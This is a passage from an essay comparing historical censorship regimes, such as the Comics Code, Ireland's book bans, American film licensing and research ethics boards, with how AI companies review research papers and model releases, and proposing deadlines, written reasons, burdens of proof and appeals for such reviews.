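"Judgment Day", by the writer Al Feldstein and the artist Joe Orlando, first appeared in 1953, before the code. An astronaut from Earth inspects a planet where orange robots treat blue robots as inferiors, and concludes that the planet isn't ready to join the galactic republic. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and the reader sees that he is Black. When the publisher, EC Comics, wanted to reprint the story, the Authority's head, Charles Murphy, objected to the astronaut's colour. Feldstein replied that the astronaut's colour was the point of the story. Murphy then asked him to remove the beads of sweat from the man's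 skin. EC's owner, William Gaines, threatened to tell the press and printed the story unchanged.

This account comes mainly from Feldstein and Gaines, who disliked Murphy and had already lost most of their horror comics to the code. If it is broadly right, Murphy objected for a reason that was not in his own rules, and dropped the objection when someone threatened to make it public. Gaines could risk a fight because he was about to leave the comic book business. The story came out in EC's last comic book, and he moved on to *Mad*, a magazine the code did not cover. A publisher who needed seals for thirty other titles would have been more likely to recolor the astronaut.

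In 1971 the US health department asked Marvel Comics for a story warning children about drugs. The Comics Code Authority refused its seal because the code did not allow drugs to appear, even in a warning. The standard was clear, but it did not track the harm it was meant to prevent. Marvel published the three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal. They sold well, and the Authority soon changed the rule. Marvel abandoned the code in 2001, and the last publishers still using it did the same in 2011.

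### Ireland's expiring bans

Ireland's Censorship of Publications Board, created in 1929, could ban books that were "indecent or obscene" or that advocated contraception or abortion. Its five members met in private and banned works by Ernest Hemingway, Graham Greene and many of the best Irish novelists.

In 1942 the board banned *The Tailor and Ansty*, Eric Cross's record of the conversation of an old storyteller and his wife in County Cork, apparently because of its earthy remarks about animals mating. The Journal's *Couple whose book was banned celebrated* describes how Senator Sir John Keane demanded to know the board's standard and asked whether adults could read only what was safe for a child. Keane read parts of the book aloud to show how mild it was, and officials removed those parts from the parliamentary record. Another senator, Helena Concannon, defended the censors as dutiful people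 doing "dreadfully hard work" to hold back a flood of evil. She may well have been right about their motives, but she did not say what standard they applied.

Newspapers learned to be careful without waiting for the board. The Irish Times (2023) recounts that, before the board issued its first list, a Waterford editor was prosecuted for how he had reported a sexual offence, and that publishers then had to police themselves. As late as 1992, one issue of the *Guardian* did not go on sale in Ireland because it carried an advertisement for a Marie Stopes clinic.

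The 1965 ban on John McGahern's novel *The Dark*, which also cost him his job as a schoolteacher, embarrassed the government into changing the law. The minister for justice, Brian Lenihan, proposed that a ban for indecency or obscenity should lapse after twenty years, according to the Irish parliament's record of the debate, *Censorship of Publications Bill, 1967* (Oireachtas, 1967). Two weeks later, members cut this to twelve years, as the record of the later debate shows (Oireachtas, 1967). The board could ban a book again each time its ban ran out, with no limit on renewals. But it had no duty to review the old books, and if it did nothing, the bans lapsed.

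This change in the default mattered more than any new definition of "obscene" could have. It made more than 5,000 books legal at once, without anyone having to argue for each one, find a publisher willing to pay for an appeal, or get the censors to admit a mistake. The board would have had to reread thousands of old novels to keep them banned.

Bans on books about contraception and abortion did not lapse. A minister later told parliament that both practices were still illegal when the 1967 law passed (Oireachtas, 1999). Legislators had therefore put a time limit on the bans that already embarrassed them, but set none for bans on a subject where opinion was about to change. In 1976 the board banned a family-planning guide as "indecent or obscene", and the Supreme Court overturned the ban. This was the first time in almost fifty years that a court had overturned one of the board's bans, according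 to Shatter's *How the Supreme Court has Muddled the Censorship Issue*.

In March 2016 the board banned a book depicting child rape, its first outright ban of a book since 1998, according to Irish Legal News' *First book ban in two decades under Censorship of Publications Act*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Censorship law dating from 1929 to be repealed* explains that the last members' terms ended in November 2021 and the government appointed nobody to replace them. The government agreed in 2023 to repeal the law, but in April 2026 the culture minister was still promising to take the preliminary steps toward repeal "in due course", The Journal reported.

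By November 2026 the state was preparing to move 12,000 once-banned books to the National Archives and put them on public view, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ‘indecent’ and ‘obscene’ books once banned by State* (2026). The ledgers containing the board's reasons, which Keane had asked about 84 years earlier, will also be on display. The Irish blogger WorldbyStorm points out in *Banned books* (2026) that people will be able to see for the first time what motivated a ban.

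### The case for one national censor

Theatre managers mostly supported the Lord Chamberlain, while playwrights mostly opposed him. A licence cost little and in practice protected a manager from the police and from local officials who had their own standards of decency. A touring company could put on the same play in Leeds and Bournemouth without seeking each town's approval. When Parliament abolished the licence in 1968, it kept some of this protection by requiring the attorney general's consent to prosecute a play for obscenity.

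The film board had an even better argument, because a single board could give distributors far better odds of showing the same film everywhere. More than 500 local authorities could license cinemas, and by 1914 only 24 of them had accepted the board's decisions. If a distributor needs 50 towns to make a profit, and each town separately has a 5% chance of banning a given film, the chance that all 50 allow it is only about 8%. With a single board that banned one film in ten, the chance would be 90% if all 50 towns followed its decisions.

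Viewers might prefer separate decisions. The average viewer then loses 5% of films and can perhaps take a train to see them in the next town, whereas under the national board everyone loses 10% and can't see them in any town. But separate decisions let people see more only if producers would still make films that some towns will ban. In Britain, councils kept the right to overrule the board, and some used it to ban *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which the board had passed in 1979. This arrangement was a reasonable compromise, since most councils usually followed the board.

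American film studios and comics publishers could also argue that their own codes were better than a government's. They could change a code faster than a government could change a law, and nobody went to prison for breaking a code. But a private body can demand things that a government would struggle to defend in court, such as removing the sweat from a drawing of a Black astronaut.

### Who may publish research at an AI company

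OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets rules for what its models may say. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in different countries to judge sample answers, then compared their views with the document. This resembles the British film board's consultations. Companies' reviews of their own researchers' papers are much closer to the Lord Chamberlain's correspondence.

Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its checks on research papers in 2020, Reuters reported that December. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as analyzing faces and emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A manager reviewing a paper on recommendation software, the kind that picks the next video on YouTube, told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google told staff that seemingly harmless projects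 increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Of these four reasons for holding a paper, only the ethical one is clearly about protecting people outside Google.

That same month Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing those risks and that she had submitted it too late for proper review. Gebru said Google had fired her for objecting, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The criticisms of the paper may have been fair, but leaving out recent work is a common fault that scientists normally fix by adding a paragraph, and Google was already using such models in its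 search engine.

Google's AI laboratory tightened its rules on publishing research again in 2025. Seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, as summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new policies placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The main aim was to stop competitors from benefiting.

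Companies normally want to keep useful research from their competitors. Google researchers published the design behind nearly all modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. But researchers also said Google DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An unflattering comparison does very little to help competitors build a model. It mostly helps customers, and perhaps safety researchers.

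Regarding the research into OpenAI's models, a person close to the laboratory told the *Financial Times* that it does publish research on security flaws, after giving the affected company time to fix them. If so, the delay has a clear purpose and should end once the company has had that time. An outsider can't tell whether a paper has been delayed for this reason or suppressed, because in either case nothing has been published.

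OpenAI's dispute concerned economics. In late 2025 *WIRED* reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Some of its sources thought OpenAI preferred positive findings, such as a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least two employees left over the change, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who moved to the evaluation organisation METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* notes that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who left in 2024, had also found it hard to publish on topics important to him.

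OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a different explanation. He argued that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institute and, because it was putting AI into the world, people expected it to work on solutions too. This is partly right, because a company that announces mass unemployment and offers nothing else isn't very helpful. But it's a poor reason to hold back data, since other people can't work on solutions to a problem they haven't heard about.

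OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that it suppresses every unfavourable finding. In June 2026 it launched a programme to support outside research on AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). In August it published a report showing no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. Fortune (2026) noticed, deep in the report, that overall use within businesses had also been flat from about October to December 2025. However, OpenAI selects the researchers in its programme, and economists who hope to be selected may choose their questions with that in mind.

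Most of the evidence about all three disputes comes from unhappy or anonymous employees, and these companies still publish a great deal, so it would be wrong to conclude that they suppress most critical research. But the film censors' history suggests looking earlier in the process, when researchers choose their topics. A young researcher who has watched a colleague spend eight months getting a critical paper approved will probably choose another topic.

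A company could look for this by surveying researchers anonymously about which projects they had dropped and why. It could also compare how long reviewers hold papers favorable to its products with how long they hold other papers. If reviewers hold the favorable papers for three weeks and the others for four months, and outside scientists find no difference in quality, the reviewers aren't really judging the papers on quality.

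### Danger can be measured, up to a point

AI reviewers can test some of their fears, which gives them a great advantage over the censors. To find out whether a paper or model would help amateurs make a weapon, a company can give one group of volunteers access to it and another group only the internet, then set both a harmless task that needs similar skills.

Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, so the success rate rises from 10% to 30%. With groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 percentage points, so the reviewers would want a larger trial. They can run one, and a sceptic can repeat it, whereas Beckett could not have run an experiment to show the Lord Chamberlain that "bastard" was harmless.

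The test has limits. The harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one, and volunteers may try less hard than terrorists. Somebody also has to decide how large an increase is too large. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce severe risks, and two honest people could disagree about that word as easily as about "decorum", though both could see the number they were disagreeing about.

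Offence is different because a company can count how many people dislike an answer about religion or abortion, but that count doesn't measure damage and may be quite different in ten years or in another country. Some harms fall between the two. For example, researchers can study whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, but the studies take months and the results are rarely clear.

The comparison with censorship therefore fits some AI reviews much better than others. It is strong for a committee deciding whether a paper's tone is too negative, and weak for one deciding whether a model's skill at cyberattacks is too dangerous. The ban on *The Tailor and Ansty* doesn't justify publishing instructions for nerve gas. Banning a harmless book for twelve years is a real loss, but a ban can be lifted, while published instructions can't be taken back.

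### Writing a standard that someone else can apply

A company can't turn every phrase into a rule, but it can get much closer than most publication policies do. The right-hand column below gives possible replacements.

| Reason for holding a paper | How reviewers could stretch it | A version that someone else could check |
|---|---|---|
| It is "sensitive" | Hold anything that might cause bad press | It describes a security flaw, and the affected company has had less than 90 days to fix it |
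| It is "dangerous" | Hold any paper about a frightening subject | It gives missing steps for a task on a list of weapons and attacks agreed in advance |
| It is "below our standards" | Find faults only in unflattering papers | Specialists outside the team can name an error that would change the result |
| It is "strategic" | Hold evidence that a product works badly | It would help a competitor build something, and a manager has recorded that as the reason |

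People will find ways around these versions. A paper might omit the missing steps for a weapon but point so clearly to where they are that any chemist could find them. Reviewers should be able to hold such a paper under a general clause for serious dangers that the list doesn't cover, as long as they count how often they use the clause. The list is probably good if they use it twice a year, but if they use it every week, the clause has become the real standard and the company should rewrite the list.

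Ireland's expiring bans would suit most publication decisions. A hold on a paper could lapse after six months unless the reviewers renewed it, which would free papers they had blocked out of caution and then forgotten. The Google embargo has the same merit if it really ends after six months, although a result in this field can be out of date by then. But papers that would help someone cause mass deaths should stay on hold even if the reviewers are too busy to look at them again. The company should schedule new reviews of those papers, since a danger can disappear when someone develops a vaccine or the same information appears in a textbook.

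Safety reviewers should never hold back papers for commercial reasons. A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, and a manager responsible for the product can hold back a paper and openly give that reason. If safety reviewers do it, researchers will start to suspect a commercial motive whenever the reviewers call something dangerous, even when they are right.

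## Burden of proof, deadlines, written reasons and appeals

A review body with a narrow remit and a clear standard can still delay a harmless model for months without explaining why. Procedural rules can make this harder by specifying who must prove what, how soon reviewers must answer, what they must put in writing and who can overturn their decisions. Under such rules, reviewers can still stop a model, but not simply by failing to act.

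### How American courts restrained film censors

In 1915 American film censors had almost no procedural limits. Ohio let cinemas show only films that its censors considered moral, educational or harmlessly amusing. The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, argued that this violated freedom of speech. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that showing films was a business and not part of the press, so states could keep licensing films.

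In 1952, the Court changed its mind and held in *Burstyn v. Wilson* that the First Amendment protects films. New York had licensed *The Miracle*, Roberto Rossellini's short film about a poor woman who thinks her pregnancy is a miracle, then withdrawn the licence after Catholic protests because it considered the film "sacrilegious". The Court ruled that a state can't ban a film on that ground. The boards continued to operate, and in 1961 the Court ruled five to four that Chicago could require distributors to submit films in advance.

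Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, then challenged the procedure. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, he refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable film chosen to test the law. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not seeking a license.

Maryland's board had no deadline. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue, persuade a court that the Constitution protected the film, and keep it off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling took six.

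The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction in 1965 and set out the safeguards that a film licensing system needs. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a specified brief period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court's final ruling may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period compatible with a sound decision. The court must reach its final decision promptly.

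The justices worried that a wrong refusal would stand because nobody would bother to fight it. One film was seldom worth a long lawsuit to a cinema owner, and a distributor could make money from it in other states. They also thought a censor would be less sensitive to free speech than a judge, "because the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in all three reported cases. That is a small sample, and exhibitors probably appealed only when they expected to win, but the record gave little reason to think the board's refusals were reliable.

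After *Freedman*, a state could still demand to see every film and hold it briefly, but the censor could no longer make the final decision and had to persuade a judge. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago procedure under which cases took 50 to 57 days to reach court.

Maryland amended its law to provide for a prompt court ruling and to put the burden of proof on the board at every stage. Justice William O. Douglas, who opposed all film censorship, objected in a later U.S. Supreme Court case that the cost and delay of contesting a refusal still deterred people. The other three states with boards stopped censoring films within about two years of *Freedman*. Maryland's board worked under the new rules for about 16 years, until the legislature let it lapse in 1981, so the safeguards did not make prior review impossible.

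Censors could also avoid these safeguards by never issuing a formal refusal. A Rhode Island commission could not ban anything, but it sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its stock. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated this as censorship because the distributor's compliance was not voluntary.

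*Bantam Books* is a useful precedent for a company whose reviewers prefer to suggest rather than refuse. If a reviewer tells a product manager that it "might be wise to wait", and the manager knows the same reviewer will judge the next four launches, the manager will probably delay the launch. A deadline or an appeal that applies only to formal refusals would not cover that delay.

### Are research ethics boards licensing speech?

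In *The New Censorship*, the legal scholar Philip Hamburger (2004) argues that IRBs are unconstitutional for much the same reason as an old-fashioned book censor. In seventeenth-century England, the court of Star Chamber required authors and printers to get permission before printing. Judges, bishops and university officials read the manuscripts for the court and approved most of them, sometimes after making cuts. Hamburger thinks the First Amendment absolutely forbids the federal government from requiring such permission for written or spoken words.

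Hamburger next argues that federal rules make researchers get permission from an institutional review board (IRB) and define research partly by speech and writing, so a professor needs approval to ask people about their politics. The government imposes this requirement mostly through conditions on research funding, and state negligence law adds pressure, but Hamburger thinks the government can't use money to obtain what it couldn't order directly. He concludes that the harm research does to participants doesn't justify licensing, since the law has other ways to deal with that harm, and that licensing seriously harms researchers.

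Hamburger distinguishes licensing from injunctions. To get an injunction, a court order against a particular publication, the government has to take the author to court. Under licensing, everyone has to ask permission first, including the great majority whose work is harmless. An academic quoted in Reason's *Academia's Unconstitutional Restraining Order* thought it would be "a big improvement" if the government checked researchers' work only afterwards.

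Hamburger quotes several people who disagree. John Robertson, a law professor, argued that constitutional rights protect people from interference but don't entitle them to public money. He thought that if the government paid newspapers to investigate scandals, it could require an ethics committee to approve the reporters' methods. Robert Levine, an authority on research ethics, called the phrase "prior restraint" a rhetorical device and pointed out that the First Amendment does not absolutely forbid such restraints. A report for the American Association of University Professors said that researchers have a professional duty not to harm people, whoever pays for the work.

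Hamburger answers that a government choosing which projects to fund is different from one setting up a permission system for a whole university. He also thinks that a duty to avoid harm does very little to settle how to enforce it. This is a good answer for the history student recording interviews without a grant, but a much weaker one for the hexamethonium study at Johns Hopkins, because giving somebody a chemical to inhale is not speech, even if the researcher later writes about it. No court appears to have struck down the IRB rules on Hamburger's grounds.

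The First Amendment restricts governments, so an AI company can review its own papers and models without violating it. The company can still use the distinction between licences and injunctions. Researchers could publish an ordinary paper ten days after giving notice unless a reviewer raised a specific danger, and would need permission only for papers on listed subjects, such as dangerous viruses.

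### What a researcher can do after a refusal

Under the Common Rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, an institutional review board (IRB) that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond in person or in writing. The response goes to the same board. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *109.6a Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020) lets a researcher appeal in writing, but if the IRB doesn't change its mind, its decision is final. Brigham Young University's *SOP 601 IRB Communication* requires the full board to hear the appeal at a meeting, and the researcher's institution can't override the result.

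University officials can block a study that an IRB has approved, but they can't overrule its refusal. This protects the board from a dean who wants the grant money, but it also means that only the board can correct its own mistaken refusals. Canada's national research ethics policy addresses this by requiring institutions to provide an appeal committee whose members did not take part in the original decision. The committee can reconsider a refusal without giving the dean a vote.

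The American duty to give reasons also has a large gap, because it covers only refusals, and boards seldom refuse. They usually ask for changes instead, and they must tell the researcher what to change but need not explain why. A researcher who has to rewrite a consent form repeatedly therefore has less right to an explanation than one whose study the board refuses.

An AI company could easily have the same gap. A rule that required reasons only for formal stops would not cover the delays Kolter described, in which OpenAI's safety committee asked for more data.

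### Appeals in Britain and India

When Britain began requiring age ratings for videos in 1984, Parliament provided for a Video Appeals Committee to hear complaints about the film board's decisions. In 2007 the board refused to classify the violent video game *Manhunt 2*, even after its publisher had toned it down. The committee narrowly sided with the publisher. The board went to the High Court, which ruled that the committee had misread the legal test of harm. The committee reheard the case under the corrected test and still sided with the publisher. The board then gave the game an adults-only rating, about nine months after its first refusal.

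The appeal in this case worked as it should. One body decided on the merits, and a court checked that it had used the right test. But a nine-month dispute would outlast the useful life of many AI models. The committee also heard appeals only from companies that had submitted a video, so a child psychologist who thought the board had been too lenient couldn't appeal.

India set up a tribunal in the 1980s where film producers could appeal the national censors' decisions. In 2017 the censors refused to certify *Lipstick Under My Burkha*, a film about the secret lives of four women, complaining among other things that it was "lady oriented". The tribunal ordered them to certify it for adults only after some cuts, and it reached cinemas that summer.

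The Indian government abolished the tribunal in April 2021, along with several others, and sent appeals to the high courts. It argued that such tribunals had not made justice faster. The director Hansal Mehta asked how many producers could afford to go to court. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Freedman*, since a right of appeal is of little use to someone who runs out of money before the hearing. An independent producer could still challenge a ban in theory, but accepting the cuts would often be cheaper.

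### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-documented appeal body at a technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a person who posted or reported something can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own process. Meta can also refer cases. The board can order Meta to remove or restore a post, and Meta must obey unless doing so could break the law. The board's opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory.

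Meta's Oversight Board must publish its reasons in plain language and treat its earlier decisions as highly persuasive in similar cases. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member voted. Meta can change the charter only if a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees agree. An AI company could copy most of these rules fairly easily to protect its reviewers.

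The Oversight Board's timetable would be harder to copy. Under its bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Urgent cases take at most 30 days once accepted, and Meta can handle the post as it sees fit in the meantime. Six months may be tolerable for a dispute that concerns a single post and matters mainly as a precedent. But if an AI company released a downloadable model while waiting, a ruling against the release would come too late.

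Meta has honoured the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two board members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), counts more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and reports that Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". That figure is the board's own count, and Meta may have left out the most important part of a recommendation it partly adopted. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

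Some recommendations had effects. After Meta followed the board's advice and allowed Iranian protesters to post a slogan against Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the accounts the board compared. But people post billions of items on Meta's services every day, so 200 decisions can directly correct only a tiny fraction of the mistakes. The board's influence depends on Meta applying the reasoning in those decisions to other posts, which Meta has to do only if it finds that technically and operationally feasible.

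The Oversight Board's work has moved towards AI and penalties on whole accounts. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026). In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the board found that the councillor's video, which Meta had decided to leave up, contained hate speech against refugees. The board also raised concerns about due process in its first review of how Meta disables accounts, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

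The Oversight Board's main weakness is money, because Meta can't take back its past payments to the board's trust but can decline to make more. In 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, was sending it fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. That May, the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board would have enough money to continue through 2028.

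Meta's new funding for its Oversight Board was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. In 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, although the $13 million adds to whatever the board's trust still holds. The members know roughly when they will next need Meta's goodwill to get more funding.

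| Appeal body | Who can appeal | Can it reverse an approval? | Effect of a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics board | The researcher | No | The same board's second decision is usually final |
| Britain's Video Appeals Committee | The company that submitted the video | No | The film board must follow it, unless a court intervenes |
| India's film tribunal, until 2021 | The applicant | No | The censors had to follow it, unless a court intervened |
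| Meta's Oversight Board | The person who posted, a person who reported the post, or Meta | Yes | Binding on the post; advisory on policy |

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons, and to respond publicly even to advice they reject. They are recommending their own model, which they admit is far from perfect. A proposal in Lawfare calls for AI companies to build internal courts, whose rulings would gradually clarify ambiguous rules about how a model should behave. It describes a court as much better suited to this than Meta's board. Either could work for disputes over what a chatbot may say, because similar disputes recur. Past rulings would be less help with release decisions, which depend more on the latest test results.

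### Who should have to prove what

*Freedman*'s first safeguard, the burden of proof, is the hardest to apply to AI. The Supreme Court put the burden on the censor, so a film could be shown if the case against it was uncertain. Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's instead require the developer to show that a model is safe, which means it should be held back when there is doubt. Requiring reviewers to prove that a model will cause a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of review, because the strongest evidence would come only after the catastrophe had happened.

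The Court's reasoning also fits AI companies badly. It feared that a cinema owner would give up rather than fight for one film, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will fight for it. Three justices recognised a similar difference in a 1990 case about licences for sex businesses in Dallas. They thought the city should still have to decide quickly but need not bear the burden of going to court, partly because an applicant whose whole business depended on a licence had a strong reason to sue.

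The burden of proof matters only when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Suppose the tests are consistent with a risk of serious harm anywhere from 1% to 10%, and reviewers should stop anything above 4.8%, as in the earlier example. The model is held back if the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, but released if the reviewers have to show that it is above. Putting the burden on the developer is clearly better for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

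Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every possible use, and a reviewer can always think of one more test. The burden of proof should therefore shift between the developer and the reviewers. The developer would first have to provide a fixed set of evidence, including test results and an argument that the safeguards are adequate. If the reviewers still wanted to hold back the model, they would have to identify a specific gap in that evidence, explain how it could hide a serious danger, and name the result that would satisfy them. They would not have to prove that the danger was real.

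Reviewers should bear the full burden of proof when they object to a research paper that contains no dangerous details, or to a minor update that the company can withdraw within an hour. *Freedman*'s rule fits these cases well because a wrong approval would do little harm.

### Deadlines without automatic approval

A deadline can do serious damage if silence counts as approval. Executives could send the reviewers five models in the same week and wait for the deadline to pass. Reviewers who fell ill, or who were waiting for test results the product team had promised, would by default approve a model they had never examined. If the model was downloadable, the company couldn't correct the mistake after release.

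Reviewers can be given a deadline without the model being released automatically if they miss it. They might have ten days to approve the model, refuse it or ask for more time, with written reasons in each case. If they missed the deadline, the model would stay unreleased and the case would go to an appeal panel, which would have three days to decide what to do. The panel must not consist of the executives who want to launch, because a missed deadline would then amount to approval after a short delay.

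Even this kind of deadline has risks. In 1992 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration money for faster reviews, and the agency agreed to target dates, although missing one did not automatically approve a drug. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their target dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed some of their data. If the finding was right, reviewers who were running out of time sometimes approved drugs when they should have asked for more time. An AI company should therefore make it easy for reviewers to get an extension when they have a good reason, and avoid judging them by how often they meet the deadline.

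One page of written reasons is enough to say what the reviewers don't know, why it matters and what would settle it. Reviewers should have to write such a page for any request that holds up a launch, even if they call it a question. The company may have to keep some details from the public, but the product team and the appeal panel should see everything relevant.

### Appeals against approvals

If only the product team can appeal, a review body will become more lenient over time. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse ten models and wrongly approve another ten, and an appeal panel corrects half of the mistakes it hears. If it hears only appeals against refusals, five wrong refusals and all ten wrong approvals will remain. Reviewers will also notice that nobody ever overturns an approval, so approving is safer for their reputations.

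Experience with social media suggests that appeals will reveal both overly strict and overly lenient decisions if people can challenge both. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the European Union, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with 52% of platforms' decisions to remove content and 63% of their decisions to leave it up. People tend to bring disputes they expect to win, so platforms' overall error rates are surely much lower. But a body that heard only complaints about removals would have missed all the mistaken decisions to leave content up.

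Safety staff at an AI company should be able to appeal to a panel when the review body approves a launch. The launch has to wait while the panel considers the appeal, or the panel may rule on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. To stop one anxious employee from delaying every launch, the company could require each appeal to cite specific evidence that the reviewers missed or misread, limit the wait to three days unless the panel extends it, and let the panel dismiss weak appeals within hours.

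Safety engineers will appeal less often than product managers, even if both have the same right to appeal. A product manager who appeals is doing what their boss wants, while a safety engineer who appeals may annoy the whole company a day before launch. The engineer will need some protection from retaliation, as does anyone who makes an internal complaint.

### A dispute over three more weeks

A hypothetical example shows how these rules might work together. A company tests whether its models can break into computer systems by giving them 40 practice attacks. A model that succeeds in fewer than 40% of the attacks can be released normally. One that succeeds in 40% to 50% can be released only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Above 50%, the company must also install stronger safeguards before releasing the model to anyone. The appeal panel has three members from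 outside the company, including a computer security specialist, and none of them owns shares in it.

On day 1 the product team submits a model that succeeded in 18 of the 40 attacks, or 45%. The team proposes to launch it on day 15, only to vetted customers. The reviewers have until day 10 to answer.

On day 4 the reviewers ask for three more weeks. They explain in writing that 40 attacks are too few, because the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 60%. The testers also stopped each attack after an hour, but a criminal could leave the model running overnight. The reviewers want 120 new attacks lasting up to a day each, and say they will apply the company's existing limits to the result.

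On day 5 the product team objects. It accepts that longer attacks are worth testing, but points out that the company could run many of them at once and that a competitor is about to launch. It asks the panel to approve the launch or at least shorten the delay.

On days 6 and 7, the panel reads two pages from each side and questions the engineer who runs the tests, while the model stays unreleased. On day 8, the panel rules that the reviewers have identified a real gap, so the hold stands. It also finds that they have not shown why the work needs three weeks, so it moves their deadline to day 20 and tells the company to provide the extra computers.

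The results are ready on day 20. The model succeeded in 57 of the 120 attacks, or 47.5%, and the reviewers approve a release to vetted customers. They send the decision and the test records to the product team and the safety staff.

On day 21 a safety engineer appeals against the approval, which delays the launch. She says that in six of the attacks recorded as failures, the model had found a way in but could not finish because the testing software crashed. Counting those as successes would raise the total to 63, or 52.5%.

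On day 23 the panel accepts four of her six examples. That brings the total to 61 successes, or 50.8%, just over the limit. The product team replies, correctly, that a difference of one or two attacks could easily be luck. The panel answers that the company set the limit before anybody knew the result, and that the developer has to show the model is below it. The company spends a week installing the stronger safeguards, the reviewers check them on day 30, and the model goes to vetted customers on day 31.

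The launch is 16 days late instead of the 21 days the reviewers first wanted, and the model has better protection than they finally asked for. A real dispute would probably be messier, and the panel might have to decide without an engineer who had noticed the crashes. The engineer could appeal only because the reviewers had sent her the approval and the test records before the launch.

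## How to tell whether review prevents harm

In the hypothetical dispute over cyberattack tests, the company launched its model 16 days late with stronger safeguards. The procedure worked, but nobody would ever learn whether the original launch would have hurt anyone. A real review body can also follow fair rules for years without anyone finding out whether it prevents harm.

A review body is effective if it reduces serious harm by enough to justify the time and money it takes. People often judge it by how active, strict or compliant it is, because these are easier to see, but none of them shows that it prevents harm. A board may meet every week and ask for hundreds of changes that protect nobody. It may refuse many proposals, but the wrong ones. It may also follow every rule and keep perfect minutes, yet still approve something dangerous. *Effectiveness vs Efficiency*, from AEREO, a group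 of research ethics specialists, points out that how fast a board reviews a study is no indication of how well it protects people.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

If an institutional review board (IRB) makes a researcher halve the dose of a drug and no volunteer falls ill, the change may have saved a life, or the original dose may have been safe. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch noted in slides published by MPOG (2024), a hospital research network, that an IRB's costs are easy to measure but the harm it prevents is much harder. IRBs are also only one of several protections, so the researcher's own caution or the drug company's safety staff may be the reason nobody was hurt.

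Applicants also change their plans because they expect a review. Suppose researchers would propose 100 studies a year without a board, ten of them dangerous. With a board, they make eight of the ten safe before applying, and the board catches one of the other two. The board has prevented nine dangerous studies but recorded only one catch. Another board, whose researchers planned only two dangerous studies out of 100, could have the same records after preventing one.

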